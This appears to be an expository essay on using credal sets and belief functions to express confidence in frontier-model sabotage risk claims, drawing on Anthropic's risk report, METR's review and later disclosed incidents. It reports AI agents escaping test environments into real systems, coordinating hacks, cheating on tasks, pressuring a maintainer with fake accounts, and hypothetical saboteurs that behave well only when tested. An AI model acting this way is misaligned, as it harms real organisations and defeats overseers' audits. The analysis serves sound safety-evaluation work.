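# Imprecise Probabilities for Expressing Confidence in Claims about Frontier Model Safety

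## Safety claims about frontier models and the evidence behind them

Imprecise probabilities express uncertainty with bounds, or with a set of probabilities, instead of the usual single number. A forecaster who puts the chance of rain at 30% gives a point probability, which is a single number between 0 and 1 for how likely a claim is. A forecaster who thinks the data support no range narrower than 10% to 50%, and reports that range, gives an imprecise probability. Two especially well-known formalisms are credal sets and belief functions. A credal set is a set of probability distributions that the evidence does not rule out. A belief function assigns support to sets of possibilities as well as to single ones, so some of the support can stay uncommitted. Engineers have used both formalisms for systems that rarely fail, and philosophers have long disagreed about whether a rational person should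 ever use imprecise probabilities instead of a single number.

Both formalisms could be useful in AI safety. Developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, publish claims about how dangerous those models are, and outside reviewers say whether they agree. The evidence is thin and partly contradictory, and the conclusions are often expressed in words such as "low" or "very low".

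### The Opus 4.6 report and its reviewers

Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* of February 2026, on its model Claude Opus 4.6, opens with the verdict that the overall risk is "very low but not negligible". Sabotage here means that a model, acting on its own inside an organisation that relies on it, tampers with that organisation's systems or decisions in a way that raises the risk of a later catastrophe. The report does not cover deliberate misuse by humans.

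Anthropic bases the verdict on four claims. The first is that models trained by its current methods are relatively unlikely to have dangerous goals that they pursue consistently. The second is that its alignment assessment, which combined simulated scenarios, study of the model's internals and monitoring of real use, found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6. The third is that the model is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from that assessment. The fourth is that the model's limited ability to reason out of sight and carry out long plans makes ambitious harm very difficult under Anthropic's monitoring. Anthropic has "high but not perfect confidence" that the assessment's results rule out consistently pursued dangerous goals. It thinks that none of the first three claims would be enough alone, but that the evidence for all three together makes the chance of such goals very low.

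In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low but not negligible. But METR graded each claim separately, and it recorded its position as "Uncertain" on the claim that Opus 4.6 could not hide bad goals. Its main worry was evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. Anthropic had relied heavily on synthetic scenarios, which METR expected models to see were artificial. METR also listed misbehaviour that fitted poorly with the reassuring claims. On one set of long software tasks, Opus 4.6 cheated in more than 10% of runs, probably over twice the rate of its predecessor, though METR warned that the comparison was not rigorous.

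METR's other large objection concerned capability. Anthropic's case that the model could not yet replace a junior researcher rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. In the final count, none of them thought the model could do so within three months. METR pointed out that five had initially answered differently. They changed their answers after Anthropic followed up with them, and the follow-up may have pressured them.

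METR wrote that it would have been less confident in its conclusion if the public had not already used Opus 4.6 for weeks without major incidents or dramatic new demonstrations of capability. Private answers from Anthropic also led METR to drop or downgrade several objections. In one answer, Anthropic disclosed that its experiments with SHADE-Arena, a test of whether a model can complete a hidden side task unnoticed, had methodological problems and had probably overstated the model's skill. This made METR slightly less worried about that skill, but slightly more inclined to expect undetected errors in Anthropic's other experiments.

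### Chance, claim and confidence

"The risk is very low" conflates the chance of an event, the truth of a claim about that chance, and somebody's confidence in the claim. Here the event is a catastrophe that Opus 4.6's misaligned actions help to cause, and the claim is that its chance is very low. Anthropic's overall assessment doesn't quantify "very low", but if it meant "below 1 in 1,000", the claim would be true at a chance of 1 in 5,000 and false at 1 in 50. Confidence is how sure a reviewer is that the claim is true. METR's remark about the weeks of public use concerned its confidence in the claim and didn't change the claim itself.

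A reviewer can be highly confident in the claim and still have reason to worry about a catastrophe. Suppose a reviewer is 90% sure that the chance of catastrophe is about 1 in 2,000, well under the threshold, and gives the other 10% to the possibility that the argument is wrong and the chance is 1 in 20. The reviewer's overall probability of catastrophe is then 0.9 × 0.0005 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.00545, more than five times the threshold. Nearly all of that probability comes from the case in which the argument is wrong.

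The 90% in that sum and the resulting 0.00545 are both credences, or degrees of belief in a claim. A reader who sees only the final figure cannot tell whether it reflects a well-measured failure rate or a modest doubt about a whole line of reasoning, though a defender of point probabilities can fairly reply that the figure already takes that doubt into account.

Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty call for different work. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from variation in the world. A language model samples its output, so the same prompt can lead to sabotage in one run and honest work in the next. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge. Opus 4.6 either has a dangerous goal or doesn't, but nobody can directly observe which. Repeating a test gives a more precise estimate of how often the model misbehaves in that test, but does little to establish whether the test resembles real use.

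A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. The Opus 4.6 report has roughly that form, and METR objects to particular parts of it. Methods for scoring safety cases are meant to determine how far a doubt about one part should lower confidence in the conclusion.

### Few failures to count

No AI model has caused a catastrophe of the kind at issue, so nobody can estimate the probability of one from past frequency. Anthropic instead examines eight intermediate outcomes, including a model planting flaws in code and a model poisoning its successors' training data. There is little data on these outcomes either, and most of the evidence comes from tests in which nothing alarming happened.

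The rest of the evidence is indirect. Opus 4.6 sometimes got dates wrong and deleted files by accident, which Anthropic takes as a sign that the model is too unreliable to conceal a goal across many tests. Anthropic also tried its audit methods on models it had made to misbehave. One automated audit caught the problem in 7 out of 10 cases without human help, on a model much weaker than Opus 4.6. Anthropic also tested whether a model could misbehave so rarely that testing would miss it, but often enough that it would still happen in a large deployment. It had failed to draw out the model's full ability in this test, and it placed no confidence in the results.

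### Clean audits and real intrusions

Anthropic says the biggest challenge in its alignment assessments is that models can recognise when they are being tested. For Opus 4.6, it ran most of the important tests both with and without an intervention on the model's internal activations meant to suppress any impression of being tested. It also drew on data from real use, and judged the problem adequately managed for the time being. It had been less confident about Claude Haiku 4.5, an earlier and smaller model. In that model's system card, quoted by the software developer Willison, Anthropic withheld the full results of one test suite because the model's reasoning so often showed that it recognised the scenarios.

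A different kind of evidence came on 21 July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of a test environment and into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes agents that used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate a hack lasting several days. OpenAI did not know about the hack at the time, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

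Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its own evaluation runs and found six in which Claude models had entered the real systems of three organisations, as it disclosed on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The prompts had described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Anthropic judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, because the models seemed to believe that their targets were part of the exercise.

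Six weeks later, on 9 September, Anthropic reversed its verdict after analysing the same transcripts of the three incidents more closely than it had in July. It now called the behaviour misaligned, because the models had tended to explain away evidence that the internet was real and had pursued their task recklessly. It regretted drawing such strong conclusions about what Claude believed from what Claude said it believed. Anthropic added that its pre-release audits had not indicated misalignment this severe.

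The September post also disclosed a fourth intrusion, by an early version of Opus 4.6. It took place in January 2026, the month before the risk report, but Anthropic found it only in August. The intrusion is perhaps only weak direct evidence against "very low", because the model was an early checkpoint in a hacking exercise, and Anthropic found no goal beyond the assigned task and no attempt at concealment in any of the four incidents. However, it weakens the inference from "no incident has come to light" to "no incident has happened". METR's confidence had relied on a similar inference, though from the absence of known incidents in public use.

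The measured frequency of such behaviour depends heavily on the evaluation. Six runs in 141,006 is about 1 in 23,500, but that figure pools many kinds of evaluation. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested Claude Mythos 5, one of the models in Anthropic's July disclosure, with internet access deliberately switched on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs, or 21%. In the worst case, according to AISI (2026), the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer into accepting it, though it caused no real-world harm. When Anthropic simulated such exercises, using an automated auditor that tries to provoke bad behaviour, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action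 in 82% of runs. A claim about ordinary use needs the rate in ordinary use, which none of these exercises measured.

Test recognition also makes the bad results harder to interpret. In every simulated run in which Mythos 5 did severe harm, it had correctly reasoned that the situation was in some way fake. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) advise against discounting those runs on that ground and recommend treating misbehaviour as important evidence whether or not the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. In their replications, the model frequently attacked even in situations where it stated, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

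### Two reviewers and 300 clean tests

In a hypothetical audit, auditors give a model 300 tasks that it could sabotage, and it sabotages none of them. Two reviewers then assess the claim that the model would not sabotage real work in deployment. Reviewer A finds the result reassuring, but Reviewer B suspects that the model recognised the tests.

Point probabilities can express this disagreement perfectly well. Let both reviewers begin with a credence of 10% that the model is a saboteur, and let both assume that a saboteur who failed to recognise the tests would take each chance with probability 1%, independently of the others. Such a model would pass all 300 tasks with probability 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049. An honest model passes for certain. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then brings A's credence in sabotage down to

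(0.1 × 0.049) / (0.1 × 0.049 + 0.9 × 1) ≈ 0.005,

or half a percent. B thinks it as likely as not that a saboteur would recognise the tests and behave perfectly throughout. For B, a saboteur passes with probability 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.049 ≈ 0.52, and the credence falls only to about 5.5%. With 3,000 clean tasks in place of 300, A's figure would drop practically to zero and B's to 5.3%.

B has no data to support the assumption that recognition is "as likely as not". B's answer would have been 2.6% if B had put the chance of recognition at 20%, and 9.1% if B had put it at 90%. A's assumptions are no better supported. A saboteur that acted on one opportunity in 1,000 would pass all 300 tasks about 74% of the time without recognising anything, and A's credence would then be 7.6%.

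A report on this model could give the average of the two reviewers' original figures, 3%, or the range from 0.5% to 5.5%. It could instead state how much of the evidence supports the claim, how much opposes it and how much is inconclusive, or use only the words "very low".

A good format should represent the evidence accurately. It should let readers distinguish a 3% based on thousands of observed failures from a 3% that is a compromise between two incompatible readings of the same tests. It should also avoid exaggerating ignorance. A set of 300 clean tasks provides some evidence, which a report of "anywhere between 0 and 1" would ignore. The format should also include a sound way to combine assessments. A and B have read the same 300 transcripts, so combining their opinions should not count as 600 tests or hide their disagreement.

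A single probability is easier to use than a range when deciding whether to release a model. A decision-maker can multiply it by the harm a disaster would cause and compare the result with the benefits of release. With a range, the decision-maker needs a further rule to reach a decision.

Finally, a reader should be able to check the statement. A forecaster who gives many point probabilities can score them against what happens, but a wide enough range or a phrase like "very low" is hard to prove wrong. METR complained that Anthropic never said, even roughly, how much misbehaviour would contradict its conclusion about dangerous goals. A few months earlier, in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR had also asked Anthropic to specify which pieces of evidence would change the conclusion if they turned out differently. Checking also depends on access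 to the evidence. Some of METR's reasons for trusting the Opus 4.6 report are in private correspondence, and Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed part of the company's August 2026 risk report from that document alone.

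## Credal sets: stating confidence as a range of probabilities

After the same 300 clean tests, Reviewer A had a credence of 0.5% that the model was a saboteur, and Reviewer B had 5.5%. A credal set can hold both opinions, provided that the evidence rules out neither. The lower probability of a claim is the smallest probability that any distribution in the set gives it, and the upper probability is the largest. If the set contains A's distribution and B's, the claim "the model is a saboteur" has a lower probability of 0.5% and an upper probability of 5.5%. Its denial has a lower probability of 94.5% and an upper probability of 99.5%. Chau, Caprio and Muandet (2025), in *Integral Imprecise Probability Metrics*, give the general rule that the upper probability of a claim is one minus the lower probability of its denial. A point probability is the special case of a set with one member.

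Many writers also require the set to be closed and convex, so that it includes its own limits and every weighted average of its members. The averages never change a claim's lower or upper probability, but they can add opinions that nobody holds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) describes two people who both regard X and Y as independent. One gives each event a probability of 1/3, and the other gives each 2/3. Averaging the two distributions equally gives a probability of 5/18 that both X and Y occur, whereas independence would require 1/4. If X is a failure of the audit and Y a failure of the monitoring, the two failures are correlated under the average, even though both people consider them independent.

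A credal set also contains information that the probability ranges for individual claims leave out. Every probability distribution in the set gives "the next 1,000 tasks will be clean" at most the probability it gives "the next task will be clean", but if the ranges for the two claims overlap, the ranges alone don't show this.

### Prices and committees

Peter Walley, a statistician whose 1991 book gave imprecise probability its name, explained the two bounds through bets on a ticket that pays $1 if a claim is true and nothing if it is false. A person's lower probability is the highest price they will pay for the ticket, and their upper probability is the lowest price they will sell it for. *Exchangeable lower previsions* (2008) points out that ordinary probability theory assumes a person will either buy or sell at almost any price. Someone with a point probability of 3% buys below 3 cents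 and sells above 3 cents, while someone with a range from 0.5% to 5.5% buys below half a cent, sells above 5.5 cents and declines to trade in between.

The prices must be consistent with one another. A person who pays 70 cents for a ticket on "the next task will be clean" and 40 cents for a ticket on "it will not" spends $1.10 to collect $1. Walley's theory rules out such sure losses, and its coherence condition also rules out milder inconsistencies. Suppose someone would pay 30 cents for a ticket on 1,000 clean tasks in a row, but no more than 20 cents for one on the first 500 of them. The second ticket wins whenever the first does, so the 20-cent limit is too low.

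The philosopher Jon Williamson objects that a person may refuse every bet except at absurdly good odds, and that such refusals show little about what the person thinks. Forcing the person to name a single price, he argues, would at least show something. Mark Kaplan, another philosopher, answers that a person who is forced to name a number and says 0.8 may have no reason for choosing 0.8. Both points apply to safety reports. A developer forced to give a single probability may have no reason for that number, but a developer that reports a wide range may be reluctant to commit itself rather than especially unsure.

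A credal set can also represent a committee. Each member has a complete set of point probabilities, and the person or organisation that owns the set holds firmly only what all the members agree on. This suits A and B, who are two people, but Isaac Levi, an early philosophical defender of credal sets, argued that a single person can be divided in the same way. He distinguished such a person from someone who has a definite credence but has not worked out what it is. A report of "0.5% to 5.5%" could mean either, and the difference matters to a reader because more introspection would narrow the range of someone with a definite credence, while only more evidence or argument would narrow the range of someone who is divided.

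### Updating every member

To update a credal set, a reviewer applies Bayes' rule to each member separately and then finds the new smallest and largest values. Suppose Reviewer A starts with a range of 1% to 50% for the probability of sabotage, instead of a single credence of 10%. A still gives a saboteur a probability of 0.049 of passing all 300 tests. The 1% member falls to 0.05% and the 50% member falls to 4.7%, and these are the ends of the new range.

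The range is now much narrower in percentage points, but its highest odds are still 99 times its lowest, because Bayes' rule multiplied every member's odds by the same factor, 0.049. Evidence can even widen a range, an effect philosophers call dilation.

### The 300 clean tasks again

A and B reasoned about two types of model, saboteur and honest. Walley's imprecise beta model instead uses an unknown chance θ that the AI model sabotages any given task. (It is the two-outcome case of Walley's imprecise Dirichlet model, which handles any number of outcomes.) Its credal set consists of beta distributions, a standard family of distributions over an unknown chance. Each has two positive parameters, α and β, which act like counts of sabotaged and clean tasks from imaginary earlier observations. Real observations add to these counts, so after 300 clean tasks, the probability of sabotage on the next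 one is α / (α + β + 300).

Walley fixes the total of the imaginary counts, α + β = s, and lets the sabotaged share t = α/s take every value between 0 and 1. Before any test, the probability of sabotage on the first task is t, which could be anything. After 300 clean tasks it is st / (300 + s), so the range is

[0, s / (300 + s)].

With s = 1 the upper bound is 1/301, or about 0.33%, and with s = 2 it is about 0.66%. The bounds are limits that the members approach as t nears 0 or 1. Bernard (2006), in *The Imprecise Dirichlet Model*, explains s as the number of observations that halves the width of the range. The larger s is, the more slowly the prior's influence fades as data accumulate.

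A developer will also want to know the probability that the next 1,000 tasks are all clean. This is a product of 1,000 factors, each the probability that a task is clean given that all the earlier ones were. For the most pessimistic members with s = 1, the factors are 300/301, 301/302, and so on up to 1,299/1,300. Nearly everything cancels, which leaves 300/1,300 ≈ 0.23. With s = 2, the factors run from 300/302 to 1,299/1,301, and the product is (300 × 301) / (1,300 × 1,301) ≈ 0.05. For the most optimistic members, t is close to 0 and the product is close to 1. The ranges are [0.23, 1] for s = 1 and [0.05, 1] for s = 2.

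Statisticians who want a single prior for an unknown chance often choose the uniform prior (α = β = 1) or Jeffreys' prior (α = β = ½). Under the uniform prior, the product is 301/1,301 ≈ 0.23. Under Jeffreys' prior, the factors run from 300.5/301 to 1,299.5/1,300, and their product is about 0.48.

| Prior | Sabotage on the next task | 1,000 further clean tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.0033 | 0.23 |
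| Jeffreys | 0.0017 | 0.48 |
| Imprecise beta, s = 1 | 0 to 0.0033 | 0.23 to 1 |
| Imprecise beta, s = 2 | 0 to 0.0066 | 0.05 to 1 |

Statisticians offer both single priors as neutral starting points, but one gives 0.48 and the other 0.23. A reader who sees only 0.48 cannot tell that the other prior would have roughly halved it. The range shows that the difference comes from the choice of prior. Its upper bound of 1 also shows that the tests have not ruled out a model that never sabotages anything.

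The same 300 tests leave little doubt about the next task but much more about the next 1,000. Priors can still disagree after a large sample. In Bernard's example, an event never occurs in 100 observations, yet the lower and upper probabilities that its chance is at most 1 in 1,000 differ by 0.905. In the sabotage example, with s = 1, the claim "the chance of sabotage is at most 1 in 1,000" has a lower probability of 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.26 and an upper probability of 1. A developer who called the risk "very low" in that sense based only on these tests would be relying mostly on the prior.

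### When the model can tell a test from real work

All these figures depend on the assumption that the test and deployment tasks are exchangeable, meaning that the probability of a sequence of results does not depend on its order. Suppose that exactly one of the 1,300 tasks will be sabotaged. If the tasks are exchangeable, the probability that it is one of the 300 tests is 300/1,300, or 23%. But if the model recognises tests and behaves well in them, the sabotaged task will always be one of the 1,000 deployment tasks. Evaluation awareness, the problem that worried METR about Opus 4.6, therefore violates the assumption needed to treat the tests as evidence about deployment.

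Increasing s does not properly account for the possibility that the model can tell tests from real work. Suppose that a reviewer who has seen the clean tests thinks this is 50% likely. If the model can tell the difference, the tests provide no evidence about deployment, and the probability of 1,000 clean deployment tasks could be anything from 0 to 1. If it can't, setting s to 1 gives a lower probability of 0.23. The overall lower probability is then 0.5 × 0.23 + 0.5 × 0 ≈ 0.115. Setting s to 1.5 and ignoring recognition gives almost the same figure, 0.111, but the results differ as clean tests accumulate. If the reviewer's doubt about recognition stays at 50%, the lower probability after 3,000 clean tests is 0.375, and further tests cannot raise it above 0.5. With s = 1.5 and recognition ignored, it is already 0.65 and approaches 1 with more clean tests. It would approach 1 for any finite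 s, because s only sets how many tests it takes to overcome the prior.

Evidence about whether the model recognizes tests would help. Anthropic's attempts to suppress the model's impression of being tested provide such evidence, which bears on the reviewer's 50%. Records of real use also help if somebody would have noticed any sabotage, because past deployment tasks resemble future ones more closely than tests do.

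### Learning from a vacuous prior

The imprecise beta model's range for the next task starts at 0 to 1 and narrows with evidence, but the range from a credal set that contains every possible distribution does not narrow. If A's prior range for "the model is a saboteur" were 0 to 1 instead of 1% to 50%, the 300 clean tests would lower a member that began at 95.3% to 50%, and one that began at 99.95% to 99%. Every possible final credence would be held by some member, so the range would still be 0 to 1. More tests would not change this, because they multiply all the odds by a common factor and the set contains members with arbitrarily extreme odds. Philosophers call this problem belief inertia.

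This did not trouble Walley, who thought that a completely vacuous prior is a trivial model and that one should expect trivial conclusions from it. Rinard, in *Against Radical Credal Imprecision*, goes further, arguing against adopting a credence of 0 to 1 even with no relevant evidence, partly because it blocks learning in some cases. Another proposal, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as still undeveloped, changes the updating rule to remove members of the set that gave the observed evidence an extremely low probability.

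These replies are hard to accept for anyone who adopted credal sets in order to follow only the evidence, because it is unclear what justifies leaving some distributions out before there is any evidence. *Evidentialism, Inertia, and Imprecise Probability* presents this as a dilemma in which either evidence cannot narrow the set or the set seems to include something that did not come from the evidence. The philosopher Seamus Bradley replies by comparing theories on coherence, learning and insensitivity to how a problem is presented. Bradley argues that ordinary probability does reasonably well on the three together and that some imprecise models do better.

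Walley's own solution was "near-ignorance", a prior that is vacuous about some questions but not all. Piatti, Zaffalon and colleagues (2009), in *Limits of Learning about a Categorical Latent Variable under Prior Near-Ignorance*, show what the imprecise Dirichlet model implicitly assumes. In the two-outcome case, if nothing were known about θ, the probability that the first of two tasks is sabotaged and the second is clean could be as high as 0.25, its value when θ is one half. With s = 1, the model caps this probability at 0.125. The priors in the model favour values of θ near 0 or 1, which is why a few hundred clean tasks can count for so much.

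The escape works only if the observations are reliable. In *Limits of Learning from Imperfect Observations under Prior Ignorance*, Piatti, Zaffalon and Trojani (2005) consider an observer who sometimes records the wrong outcome. Their theorem implies that if the audit's monitoring has any chance of logging a sabotaged task as clean, even one in a million, the range for the probability of sabotage on the next task remains 0 to 1 after any number of clean logs. This is because the set contains priors with t so close to 1 that a run of logging errors is still the more probable explanation.

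In a numerical example with an error rate of 20%, Piatti and colleagues find that the answer stays near 0.34 for almost every value of t and climbs to 1 only when t is above 0.99999. Removing the most extreme priors therefore restores learning. If the audit's monitoring misses 1% of sabotaged tasks at random, s is 1, and the auditor excludes only priors that expect more than 99% of tasks to be sabotaged, the upper probability of sabotage on the next task returns to about 0.33%. Few people would object to that exclusion, but it is still a prior opinion about the model. Piatti and colleagues (2009) conclude that researchers should perhaps look for priors that are weak, but stronger than near-ignorance. Excluding extreme priors helps only with random errors, because a saboteur that hides from every test produces clean logs however likely it is to sabotage real work.

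### Choosing the endpoints

The analyst has to choose s. Bernard recommends 1 or 2 but describes the question as unsettled. As s approaches 0, the upper bound on the probability of sabotage after 300 clean tasks also approaches 0, as if they proved sabotage impossible. As s grows without limit, data no longer narrow the range. With s = 1, the bounds for the next task match the limits that frequentist statistics gives without a prior, and with s = 2 the set includes the uniform prior. *Imprecise Dirichlet Process with application to the hypothesis test on the probability (2014)* reports another common convention, which is to choose s so that a single observation halves the range. In the imprecise beta model that gives s = 1. The paper acknowledges that this criterion is subjective.

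In reliability engineering, the usual values of s can be too small. Troffaes, Walter and Kelly (2013), in *A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models*, study systems with four redundant components, where the danger is that several fail together. Their data contain 36 failures, none of them triple. With s = 2, an analyst who had expected 1.5% of failures to be triple would cut that figure to less than 0.1%. They judge that the model "learns too fast" from zero counts, which a clean safety audit also produces. They recommend using a range for s, which in their example runs from 1 to 10. With s = 10, the upper figure for triple failures is about 0.3%. To set the top of the range, they suggest asking how many single failures it would take to halve the analyst's upper probability of a multiple failure.

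The audit result depends heavily on the choice of s. The lower probability of 1,000 further clean tasks is 0.23 with s = 1, 0.05 with s = 2, and about 1 in 2 million with s = 10 if nothing else changes. But Troffaes and colleagues combine their larger s with prior bounds on the expected failure shares. If an auditor has grounds to cap the prior expected rate of sabotage at 1%, the lower probability with s = 10 is about 0.87. Engineers who use conservative Bayesian inference likewise state a few constraints on the prior and take the worst prior that satisfies them.

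A critic can fairly object that a range replaces one arbitrary number with two. Williamson asks why anyone who rejects a precise probability should accept a set with precise boundaries, and would stop at a single probability rather than move on to sets, sets of sets and so on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the pragmatic reply that a model of belief should be as complicated as the problem requires and no more. That seems a reasonable defence of sets in general, but it doesn't justify any particular s. The imprecise beta model helps here because the range for a smaller s always lies inside the range for a larger one, so a report can give ranges for several values of s and show how quickly the lower bound falls as s increases. Without s, the range [0.23, 1] would be about as hard to interpret as 0.48 alone.

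### A distribution over the unknown chance

A defender of point probabilities can express much of this uncertainty with a single prior. Under a uniform prior, the 300 clean tasks give a beta distribution over θ with an average of 1/302 and a 95% probability that the chance of sabotage is below 1%. The width of the distribution also shows how firmly the estimate is held, because more data would make it narrower and harder for the next result to move. A well-measured 3% and a guess of 3% therefore have different distributions, even though their averages are the same.

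The shape of the curve affects predictions too. Somebody who knew that θ was exactly 1/302 would assign a probability of (301/302)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.04 to 1,000 clean tasks. The uniform prior gives the same probability of sabotage on the next task but assigns a probability of 0.23 to 1,000 clean tasks, because θ could be much smaller than its average, which would make a long clean run likely.

Unlike the range from 0.23 to 1, the distribution can also show which values are more plausible than others. A reader might wrongly take the range's midpoint as a best estimate.

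But a distribution over chances still yields one probability for every event, and so does a distribution over opinions. If A and B get equal weight, the credence that the model is a saboteur is the average of their probabilities, 3%. The weights record the disagreement, but anyone who then maximises expected value will act exactly like someone who was never in doubt about the 3%. They will have one price for the ticket and never decline to trade. Someone could use the weights differently, for instance to penalise disagreement, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this departs from orthodox probability as much as a credal set does.

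The distribution also needs an exact shape, which 300 clean tasks do not determine. The uniform and Jeffreys' priors each give a definite curve, and neither curve shows that another prior would give a different one. The imprecise beta model is a set of such curves. Each curve shows which chances are plausible, and the spread between curves shows how much depends on the prior. Aidan Lyon has proposed adding a privileged "best guess" to a credal set, though how to interpret it remains an open question. An auditor who preferred Jeffreys' prior could then report a best guess of 0.48 that the next 1,000 tasks will all be clean, with a range from 0.23 to 1.

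## Belief functions: separating support, doubt and ignorance

A belief function, unlike a credal set, starts from how strongly the evidence supports each answer, and can leave some support uncommitted. Smets (2000), in *Belief Functions and the Transferable Belief Model*, gives the example of a witness who testifies that a murderer is a man. Suppose a detective considers the witness 70% reliable and previously thought the murderer equally likely to be a man or a woman. Ordinary probability gives 1 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.85 for a man. Smets assigns 0.7 to "a man" and nothing to "a woman", and leaves 0.3 uncommitted, because unreliable testimony is no evidence of the murderer's sex. The extra 0.15 under ordinary probability comes from the detective's prior.

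These portions of support are called masses, and they add up to 1. A yes-or-no claim has a mass for yes, a mass for no and a mass for "yes or no", which represents ignorance. Belief in the claim is the mass for yes, and the claim's plausibility is 1 minus the mass for no. The detective's claim that the murderer is a man therefore has a belief of 0.7 and a plausibility of 1. The claim that the murderer is a woman has a belief of 0 and a plausibility of 0.3.

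Reviewers A and B can use the same form. Suppose they go back to the 300 clean transcripts and read the model's reasoning as well as its actions. A finds the reasoning straightforward and records [0.6, 0, 0.4], meaning 0.6 of support for the claim that the model is safe, none against it, and 0.4 of ignorance. B finds passages where the model seems to work out what its examiners want to see, and records [0, 0.5, 0.5]. A therefore gives the claim a belief of 0.6 and a plausibility of 1, while B gives it a belief of 0 and a plausibility of 0.5. These triplets describe only what each reviewer thinks the transcripts show, so they are not conversions of the earlier credences in sabotage, 0.5% and 5.5%, which also reflected a 10% prior.

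### Three possibilities

When there are more than two possibilities, a mass can go to any group of them. In the notation of Cuzzolin (2022), in *The intersection probability*, a mass function m gives each set of possibilities a number from 0 to 1, with nothing for the empty set and a total of 1. The belief in a claim A and its plausibility are then

Bel(A) = the sum of m(B) over all sets B that lie inside A,

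Pl(A) = the sum of m(B) over all sets B that overlap A = 1 − Bel(not A).

Suppose an auditor considers three possibilities: the model is honest, it is an open saboteur that would sabotage tests as readily as real work, or it is a hidden saboteur that recognises tests and behaves well in them. Clean tests count against the open saboteur but cannot distinguish between the other two, so the auditor assigns a mass of 0.4 to "honest or hidden". The auditor also assigns 0.2 to "honest" based on records of real use, 0.1 to "open or hidden" because of some cheating on unrelated tasks, and the remaining 0.3 to "honest, open or hidden".

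| Claim | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Open saboteur | 0 | 0.4 |
| Hidden saboteur | 0 | 0.8 |
| Saboteur of either kind | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Honest or hidden saboteur | 0.6 | 1 |

The belief in "honest or hidden saboteur" is 0.6, although the beliefs in its two parts add up to only 0.2. A probability distribution would have to divide the remaining 0.4 between them, but the clean tests give no grounds for any particular division.

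Now suppose the auditor establishes that the model cannot recognise tests, which rules out the hidden saboteur. Each mass moves to the possibilities that remain in its set, and Smets named the transferable belief model after this movement. The 0.4 from the clean tests now supports "honest" alone, so the belief in honesty rises from 0.2 to 0.6, while its plausibility stays at 0.9. The increase of 0.4 is the part of the case for honesty that depended on whether the model could recognise tests.

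### Strength of evidence or bounds on a probability

Every belief function determines a credal set. As *Quantifying knowledge with a new calculus for belief functions* (2015) explains, this credal set contains every probability distribution that results from dividing each mass among the members of the set it is assigned to. In the auditor's original assessment, the probability of honesty therefore ranges from 0.2, its belief, to 0.9, its plausibility. Halpern (2018), in *Using Sets of Probability Measures to Represent Uncertainty*, states the general theorem that belief is the lower probability of the credal set and plausibility the upper.

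For a yes-or-no claim, the conversion also works in reverse. The earlier range of 0.5% to 5.5% for sabotage becomes a mass of 0.005 on sabotage, 0.945 on its denial and 0.05 on ignorance. With three possibilities, the conversion can fail. One example is the set of all distributions that give none of the three more than 50%. Each pair of possibilities then has a lower probability of 0.5, and each single possibility has a lower probability of 0. A matching belief function would need a mass of 0.5 on each of the three pairs, or 1.5 in total, but masses must sum to 1. Halpern gives another counterexample, using two distributions over four outcomes, and concludes that lower probabilities can express strictly more than belief functions.

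The statistician Glenn Shafer developed the theory in a 1976 book, building on Arthur Dempster's work on upper and lower probabilities. *A Mathematical Theory of Evidence turns 40* (Shafer, 2016) describes measuring evidence by comparing it with a scale of imaginary witnesses whose reliabilities are known. On this reading, A's 0.6 means that the transcripts support safety about as strongly as the word of a witness who is reliable 60% of the time. Shafer did not mean belief as a bound on a probability. He accepts that someone could build a theory from lower bounds, as Walley did, but calls it "a different theory".

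The two readings agree until new information arrives. When the auditor rules out the hidden saboteur, moving the masses gives honesty a range of 0.6 to 0.9, while updating every member of the credal set by Bayes' rule gives a range of one third to 1. The low end comes from a distribution that put all of the 0.4 on the hidden saboteur. Bayes' rule removes that 0.4 instead of passing it to "honest", which leaves 0.2 for honesty and 0.4 for the open saboteur.

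Specialists disagree about which answer to prefer. Smets considers the bounds reading a serious confusion because it assumes a true but unknown probability, which the transferable belief model does not. *A New Approach to Updating Beliefs* (2013) accepts both readings but recommends treating belief functions as generalised probabilities when updating beliefs. Laskey (2013), in *Belief in Belief Functions*, traces the difference to the fact that a belief function does not condition on the parts of the evidence that have no specified probabilities, so two situations that call for different Bayesian answers can produce the same belief function.

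The auditor's choice depends on what the 0.4 represents. If it measures how far the tests can be trusted, and the news about recognition doesn't change that, moving it to "honest" makes sense. If it is the probability of a mixed group of honest models and hidden saboteurs in unknown proportions, the wider range is right. When a safety report gives a belief of 0.6, readers need to know which interpretation it uses so they can update the belief on new evidence.

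### Lohn's half-seen die

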